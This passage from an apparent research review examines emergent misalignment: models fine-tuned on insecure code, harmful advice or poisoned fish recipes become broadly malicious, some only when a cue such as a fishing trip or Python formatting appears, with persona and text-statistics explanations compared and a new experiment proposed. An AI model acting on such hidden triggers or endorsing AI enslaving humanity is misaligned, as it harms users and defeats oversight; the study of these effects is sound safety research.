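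Distance does not explain the split any better. Medical and legal advice have a similar format, and there is no obvious reason why a question about one's own values should be close to medical advice but far from legal advice. The researchers do not know which property of the data produces the split. Each dataset had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the split itself is unlikely to be, because it appeared in two model families.

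### Coarser characters

Costa and Vicente tested for persona-model collapse by having each model answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. The model rated each of 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times per character. If fine-tuning had only made the Assistant more malicious, the model's answers as the tour guide should have stayed much the same.

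The model's portrayals of the tour guide and the other characters became cruder. GPT-4o gave the extreme ratings, 0 and 5, in 19% of its answers before the training, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Three other model families changed in the same direction. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose from 30% to 60% after training on insecure code but fell slightly after training on secure code.

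The characters also became less steady. Across the four families, the typical spread of one character's repeated answers to the same question roughly quadrupled after fine-tuning on insecure code. It also grew about two and a half times after secure code, so fine-tuning on any code accounts for much of the increase. After secure code, however, most of the variation was by a single point. After insecure code, GPT-4o's answers to the same question in the same role differed by four points or more in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

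General incompetence does not explain this. None of the four families showed a detectable loss on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 300 trials of a task that required looking up a number in a table and replying with only that number.

To look for a change inside the network, Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 role descriptions. They summarized the variation between roles with the participation ratio,

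$$\text{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the roles vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the others, PR is $k$. Moving every role the same distance towards evil leaves PR unchanged. In the last layer, PR fell 10.5% after insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra fall was only half a point, and each condition had a single training run. The internal evidence for collapse is therefore much thinner than the behavioural evidence.

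Costa and Vicente's results also bear on whether the Assistant has become a familiar villain. When they instructed the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness as unimportant. The models trained on insecure code, given no role to play, still rated both highly, and most of them gave high ratings to nearly every moral value. None of the toxic characters had a similar profile. A villain could again be lying on the questionnaire, but it would have to hide its values there while saying openly in other answers that AI should enslave humanity.

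The spillover account does not predict these results either. It explains how insecure code strengthens toxic features, which has no particular consequence for how a model plays a botanical tour guide. The findings are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning changes *only* which character speaks, but they do little to help decide between speaker variables and simpler associations.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

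The most severe inconsistency comes from models that behave well until a prompt resembles their training data. *Conditional misalignment* describes training GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the question from a bored user mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When the question about making quick money specified "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned.

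The same happened with insecure code. When the training set was 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Telling it to format the answer as a Python string raised this to 25.0%. With that instruction, a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave 22.3%. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code removed most of the effect, but misalignment remained about ten times as common with the Python format as without it (0.41%).

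The study also supports what Tan and colleagues' results suggest, that models trained on the educational data are somewhat more malicious when a prompt mentions classes. When the researchers put the standard questions inside a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The effect was barely visible in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

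In these experiments, surface resemblance seems to trigger the misbehaviour, since fish have nothing to do with malice. Yet once the cue is present, the misbehaviour extends well beyond the training data, which contained no advice about money or boredom. Associations between text features could explain both the narrow cue and the broad response, but so could a character that appears only in certain contexts.

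### What a changing cast would still rule out

The persona explanation can account for all of these findings if training shifts a distribution over characters and each prompt then narrows it. A prompt about a fishing trip selects the poisoner, a Python template selects the saboteur, and the distance effect follows because training changed the characters' weights most for prompts like the training data. This is a legitimate reading of the persona selection model, and *Conditional misalignment* uses the term "conditional personas". But if the weights can depend on the prompt in any way and new characters can always be added, the explanation fits every possible result.

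It rules something out once the number of characters is fixed. Suppose there are only two, an ordinary assistant and a villain. Ask one fixed set of questions after different cues, and let $w$ be the villain's weight after a given cue. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the rates at which the assistant and the villain show trait $k$, the model's rate is

$$r_k = a_k + w\,(b_k - a_k).$$

Every trait depends on the same $w$, so the traits must rise and fall together. Suppose the assistant deceives in 2% of its answers and is never cruel, while the villain deceives in 60% and is cruel in 30%. A cue that gives the villain a weight of one tenth produces 7.8% deception and 3% cruelty, and a cue that gives it a weight of one half produces 31% and 15%. The two rates lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, whatever the cue. A cue that produced 31% deception without any cruelty would therefore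 refute the two-character account. With three characters, the points may fill a triangle, which is a looser constraint.

(The questions have to stay the same because even a consistent villain has more opportunity for deceit when selling insurance than when discussing the weather.)

Nobody seems to have run this test, but some existing results already seem to count against the two-character explanation. In the mixtures of insecure code and chat, average misalignment with the Python format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but misalignment on some individual questions did not. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a wish, its misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and they trained six models at several of the shares to rule out noise. If more insecure code gives the villain more weight, then under the equation each question's misalignment rate can rise or fall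 as the share grows, but it cannot switch from one to the other.

A single villain also cannot explain the models' self-descriptions, because models trained on legal advice and models trained on financial advice did harm at similar rates but described themselves in opposite terms. Domingues and colleagues likewise found that models with nearly equal overall misalignment differed in which behaviours had changed. An open villain, a secretive one and perhaps a merely careless one might be enough to explain all this. But each added character makes the persona account more complex. With ten characters, a mixture needs 209 numbers to describe 20 behaviours, which is hardly simpler than the pairwise network's 210.

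Passing the test would be evidence against many independent links, because such links would let one trait rise without the others. But the shared quantity might still be general harmfulness rather than a speaker.

### A coin that lands on the harmless side

In all of these studies, the researchers fine-tuned post-trained models. They used base models, if at all, only to predict what the post-trained versions would do. One experiment on a different question shows how much a direct comparison with a base model can reveal.

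Anthropic describes a coin-flip test in its essay on persona selection. A user writes that a coin flip will decide between two requests. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to work out how best to poison a city's water. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations on the tasks and the sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

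The next words are the user's, so a preference that belonged only to the Assistant's character should not have influenced them. The base model treats the coin as fair, so the bias must come from post-training. Emergent misalignment also appears in the base model, so a similar comparison can only show that it doesn't require post-training.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts, balanced for task order and coin side. The bias is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores zero. Most base models scored near zero, and most post-trained ones had a bias toward the harmless outcome. In one version of OLMo, the bias appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat replies. It did not appear in a sister model trained on pairs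 that differed in the quality of reasoning.

Narrow fine-tuning also changes the coin's bias. Nguyen tested public models trained on bad medical, sports and financial advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, training on sports or financial advice reduced the bias from 0.62 to about 0.11. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two datasets reversed it, to −0.14 and −0.17, so the coin was now biased towards the harmful task. The users in the training data asked ordinary, innocent questions, and the training adjusted only the replies.

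Simple spillover does not easily explain this result. The word "heads" is no closer to toxic language than "tails" is, and in this experiment each leads to the harmful task equally often, so the model has to combine the user's rule with some general expectation about what will follow. A neatly bounded character does not easily explain the result either, because the change affects a speaker the model was never fine-tuned to imitate. Perhaps the Assistant's traits leak into every speaker, which Anthropic calls "persona leakage". Or perhaps post-training gives the predictor itself a preference, so there is no separate character to leak. Nguyen concludes that the results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

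A base model may also have an internal bias even when its output treats a coin flip as nearly fair. When Nguyen read out predictions from the intermediate layers of OLMo's base model, the bias towards the harmless task reached 0.31 near the end of the network, and the final layers reduced it to 0.10. The first stage of post-training removed most of this internal bias, and the training on preferred replies produced a larger one that reached the output. The base model therefore had some preference for the harmless outcome before any Assistant training, though little of it showed in what the model wrote.

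## Changing the text a model is pretrained on

A base model can only have learned its preferences, and any link it makes between insecure code and malice, from its corpus. In ordinary text, people who plant back doors also make threats, often on the same forums, so it is hard to tell from experiments on a finished model whether it learned the link from the shared speakers or from the shared documents. Someone who controls the corpus can separate these two sources before training, by giving two traits to the same speakers while keeping them out of the same documents, or the other way round. This is the most direct test available, because it varies what author inference and restricted text statistics disagree about.

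Pre-training is expensive, however, so researchers have mostly worked backwards from finished models or trained small ones.

### Tracing persona features to documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17–35% of the answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that had become more active, and tested about 30 per model by steering well-behaved models with them. A fifth of these features caused misaligned answers. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, resembles the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o and made 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of the fine-tuning did.

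To find out what text these features come from, the team ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages included fan pages and stories about villains, and texts about domination and coercion, such as first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm were active on mocking text about almost any topic. Many of these pages portray malice without having a malicious author. A victim of abuse or a fan of a comic-book villain may be kind, so the features seem to track malice in the text at least as much as malice in the writer.

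The developers of the four models have not published their corpora, so the team took the pages from an open corpus that is probably similar. A feature's activity on a page doesn't show that such pages taught the model the feature. Adding or removing the pages during pre-training would test this, but the team couldn't afford to do so and fine-tuned the chat models on the pages instead.

They did this for three features. For each page, a language model wrote a user request that the page could plausibly answer, and the team kept the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini tidied the page but preserved its content and tone. In the other, it used the page only as inspiration for a new request and reply. The results for Gemma 3 27B were as follows.

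| Replies in the training data | Learning rate | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied human-written pages | 0.00001 | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Tidied human-written pages | 0.0001 | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New replies inspired by the pages | 0.00001 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| New replies inspired by the pages | 0.0001 | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that synthetic pairs reliably cause emergent misalignment and human-written pages with the same content do not, but their results show a less sharp contrast. At the lower learning rate, the two kinds of data led to about the same amount of misalignment. At the higher one, the web pages damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Each misalignment rate comes from 240 answers. Among coherent answers only, the rates at the higher learning rate are 6.7% for the pages and 11.5% for the synthetic pairs.

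The content of the pages did matter. When the team generated pairs from randomly chosen pages, only 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 10.4% for the villainous pages. The team could not determine whether the synthetic pairs work better because of their question-and-answer format or because a language model phrased them. The human-written chemistry answers discussed earlier also caused some broad misalignment, which suggests that machine phrasing isn't essential.

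Author inference explains the contrast fairly naturally. Giving a user villainous advice reveals much more about someone's character than reproducing a page about a villain does. Vetter and colleagues offer one possible interpretation, that fine-tuning "binds" a persona from pre-training to the assistant role. But the human-written pages were also in the assistant's turn, and some may be written in a villain's voice. If author inference is right, those pages should cause more misalignment than pages that only describe villains, which would be easy to check.

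These results are harder to explain by simple spillover, because fine-tuning on the unedited pages strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but produced few coherent malicious answers. This could be because the increases were often small, with only eight among the 200 largest in their model, or because a web page is less similar to the test questions than a chat reply is. A base model would provide a fairer test because it normally writes web pages, so fine-tuning on more of them shouldn't make it incoherent.

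### Text about how AIs behave

*Alignment Pretraining* changed the pretraining corpus itself. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, such as an AI that has to design its own successor. These documents included news stories, textbook chapters and science fiction. The AIs chose well in one model's corpus and badly in the other's. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions.

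| Pre-training corpus | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

So a base model's behaviour in the role of an AI depends on the text about AIs in its training data. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

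This fits a persona account well, since the documents describe a kind of speaker whom the model then has to play. It fits a text-statistics account about as well. For every situation in the first column, the corpus contained roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI took the good option, and the other situations involve similar risks, so a link between "AI" and cautious choices would be enough to explain the result. Training another model on documents in which human employees make the same good choices would help separate the two accounts. If that model also behaved well as an AI, the improvement would not depend on whom the documents described.

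The team also found that pretraining a model on text about well-behaved AIs does not protect it from emergent misalignment. Author inference predicts only a tiny amount of protection from making a malicious AI less likely at the start. In the invented corpus of careful, careless and malicious authors, making malicious authors ten times rarer would delay the same conclusion by only three or four insecure samples, and a typical fine-tuning set contains thousands.

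Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to varying the speaker. They inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents in a corpus. Each comment follows a marker for the assistant and judges the preceding text in the first person, according to a written set of principles. After identical post-training, a 3-billion-parameter model that saw these comments throughout pretraining followed the principles more often than one that did not. It also made the risky choice 18 percentage points less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

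In a smaller model, comments written in the third person did hardly better than no comments on the test of principles. Author inference can explain this, because only a first-person comment shows the assistant holding the values. Resemblance can explain it too, because the finished assistant also writes in the first person, so first-person comments are more like its replies. Another of the team's comparisons favours resemblance. Results on moral dilemmas improved only if the replies used in post-training were written in the same manner as the comments, while using the same assistant marker in both stages made little difference. But readers also recognise a person partly by their manner of writing, so author inference may explain this result as well.

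In a further experiment, the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle. The model pretrained on the comments still cited that principle at 21% of its usual rate, while the model pretrained without them never cited it. Post-training on some of a character's habits had brought back another that appeared only in the pre-training text. This result would be expected if post-training selects a speaker, but comments citing different principles also share much of their wording, which could also explain it.

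### Broad transfer without speakers

The comments and documents in these experiments all involve a speaker of some kind. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language that has no speaker. In each problem, the model sees a sequence of items, written as strings of meaningless tokens, and a label for one of several tasks. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last item and the first, or the most frequent item and the least frequent. They call one answer of each pair "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither is better.

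They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on problems whose answers came from either type at random, with the same probability in every task. Nothing in this corpus corresponds to an author who prefers one type. They then trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere. Finally, they gave it ten training steps on misaligned answers to one task in one "domain", a particular set of items and rules for ordering them.

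Misaligned answers to that task rose by 84–93 percentage points in all five domains. They also rose by 59–78 points in the task about frequent items and by 28–39 points in the task about first and last items, but barely rose in a task about majorities. A single direction in the model's activations controlled much of this behaviour. Adding this direction to the aligned model at five times its natural strength reduced aligned answers from 96% to 23% across all tasks and domains.

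Broad transfer and a single steering direction can thus both arise without any speakers in the corpus, which makes each weaker evidence for personas. However, the middle stage of training rewarded the aligned answer in every task, so the model learned to treat the tasks as related, much as post-training might create an Assistant with consistent habits. Omitting that stage would show whether broad transfer and a single steering direction also arise in a base model. The lack of transfer to the majority task suggests that the model had not learned one general switch between the two types of answer. The other tasks may share parts of their computation instead.

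Askin and colleagues also varied the share of misaligned answers in pre-training, from 32.5% to 100%, in a larger version of the language. When they then trained the model on misaligned answers to its easiest task, it gave misaligned answers on other tasks 15% to 18% of the time, regardless of the share. When they used the hardest task instead, the rate on other tasks rose with the share, from about 7% to 15%. Part of this rise could be left over from pre-training, since the measure does not subtract misaligned answers the model already gave before the last training stage.

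This experiment shows that pre-training can affect how broadly a model generalizes from narrow training. It can't distinguish the author-inference explanation from the text-statistics one, because changing how common an answer is does not change who gives it or what it appears next to.

### Truthful agents in arithmetic

An earlier experiment did vary how traits are distributed across speakers. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models can tell true statements from false ones because truthful sources resemble each other. To test this, they trained small networks from scratch on equations, each labelled with the agent who wrote it. Every operator symbol has a true meaning and a false one. If a symbol's true meaning is addition, a truthful agent usually writes that 3 and 2 give 5, while an untruthful agent may subtract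 and write 1.

The experiment had seven agents and four operators. During training, agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. D was mostly untruthful on those three and G was mostly truthful. The experiment tested how the network would complete equations in which D or G used the fourth operator.

In one corpus, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The network predicted that G would be truthful about the fourth operator and D would be untruthful. In the other corpus, A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The network no longer generalized the agents' behavior consistently, and it even predicted that G would be untruthful. The first corpus also contains more true equations, but that would shift the predictions for D and G in the same direction, and they moved apart.

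The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. Simple classifiers could decode the true answer from its activations in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, whichever agent the equation named. For the answers to an unrelated operation, the figures were below 50% and about 25%.

Each equation was a separate training example, so no document showed truthfulness about more than one operator, and only the agents linked the operators. This rules out direct co-occurrence as an explanation. The names of agents with similar habits probably end up close together in the network, and that closeness might explain the result. But a network that groups speakers by behavior already has something very like a speaker variable.

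Joshi and colleagues point out that real text seldom identifies its author as clearly as their training data did, and that true and false answers were equally easy to compute in their equations. For emergent misalignment, their work also lacks a test that fine-tunes the network on one trait and measures another, and a corpus in which traits appear in the same documents but belong to different speakers.

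### A crossed-corpus test

Minder and colleagues define a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. A test of author inference should therefore contrast features that persist across a speaker's documents with features that appear together within a document. Nobody seems to have run such a test in full, but it could work as follows.

Researchers could train two small base models from scratch, each on a different corpus of recipes and travel letters by 1,000 invented speakers. Trait A is a habit in recipes, such as putting nutmeg in everything, and trait B is a habit in letters, such as complaining about trains. The habits are arbitrary, so a model can learn a connection between them only from its corpus. Each document contains two texts by different speakers, each under its writer's name.

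| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 500 have both A and B, 500 have neither | 500 have only A, 500 have only B |
| Documents | Two recipes or two letters, paired at random | One recipe and one letter; A always appears with B |
| Recipes with A | Half | Half |
| Letters with B | Half | Half |

In corpus 1, the same people have traits A and B, but the two traits never appear in the same document. In corpus 2, a nutmeg recipe (A) always appears beside a letter complaining about trains (B), but a different person wrote the letter. Each trait is equally common in both corpora, so a difference in frequency can't explain the result.

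The researchers would then fine-tune each model on nutmeg recipes under a new name and have it write letters under that name. Before fine-tuning, about half the letters should complain about trains.

| Account | Complaints after fine-tuning, corpus 1 | Complaints after fine-tuning, corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant-dependent persona | No change | No change |
| Author inference | Rise | Fall |
| Restricted text statistics, co-occurrence | No change | Rise |
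| Restricted text statistics, closeness | Rise if A and B are close in the model | Rise if A and B are close in the model |
| Unrestricted text statistics | Rise if the model has learned who writes what | Fall if the model has learned who writes what |

The first row follows because neither corpus contains an assistant. Corpus 2 is especially useful because author inference and co-occurrence predict opposite changes. General damage from fine-tuning might hide a small effect, but it probably wouldn't raise the complaints in one model and lower them in the other.

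Testing the closeness account requires measuring how close nutmeg and complaints are in the first model, before fine-tuning. They may be close because the same people produce both, in which case closeness would also predict a rise in complaints. The letters of the original 1,000 speakers could then help tell the two explanations apart. Complaints should increase under every name if training strengthens a trait through its neighbours regardless of speaker, but mainly under the new name if the model has inferred what the new writer is like.

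A rise in corpus 2 would count against author inference without proving that the model relies on pairwise links. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a model learns from coherent documents to infer a hidden concept that runs through each one. The second model might learn that there are two kinds of document, one with nutmeg and complaints and one with neither. The kind of document would also be a latent variable, but it would describe documents instead of people.

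The opposite problem arises in corpus 1, where a small model may never connect a speaker's recipes with the same speaker's letters. Larger models can make such connections. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on separate documents learned hidden facts, such as the location of an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. Researchers could test the small models by leaving a few speakers' letters out of pre-training and checking whether the model predicts them correctly from the recipes, as Joshi and colleagues did with the fourth operator. If it can't, then finding no change after fine-tuning would not be evidence about how fine-tuning works.

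The two models might also learn the nutmeg habit at different speeds. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that the rate of a trained trait in its own domain often predicts its rate in new domains. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ stand for these two rates, the relationship is roughly

$$\Phi^{-1}(r_B) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. That finding concerns one trait in different domains, but it is a good reason to save each model at several points during fine-tuning and compare complaints at equal levels of nutmeg. Otherwise a model that had merely learned its recipes better might appear to generalize more.

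The experiment would need little compute, since Joshi and colleagues obtained their results with four-layer networks. However, its invented speakers would have names, unlike the anonymous, inconsistent people who write on the web. A harder version could remove the names and give each speaker a recognisable style, so that the model has to infer who is writing.

If complaints rose in the first model and fell in the second, the co-occurrence account would be false for these models, and the closeness account could explain the result only if closeness depended on who is speaking. A defender of unrestricted text statistics could accept the result without changing their view, by counting "speaker" as another regularity the model learned from its corpus.
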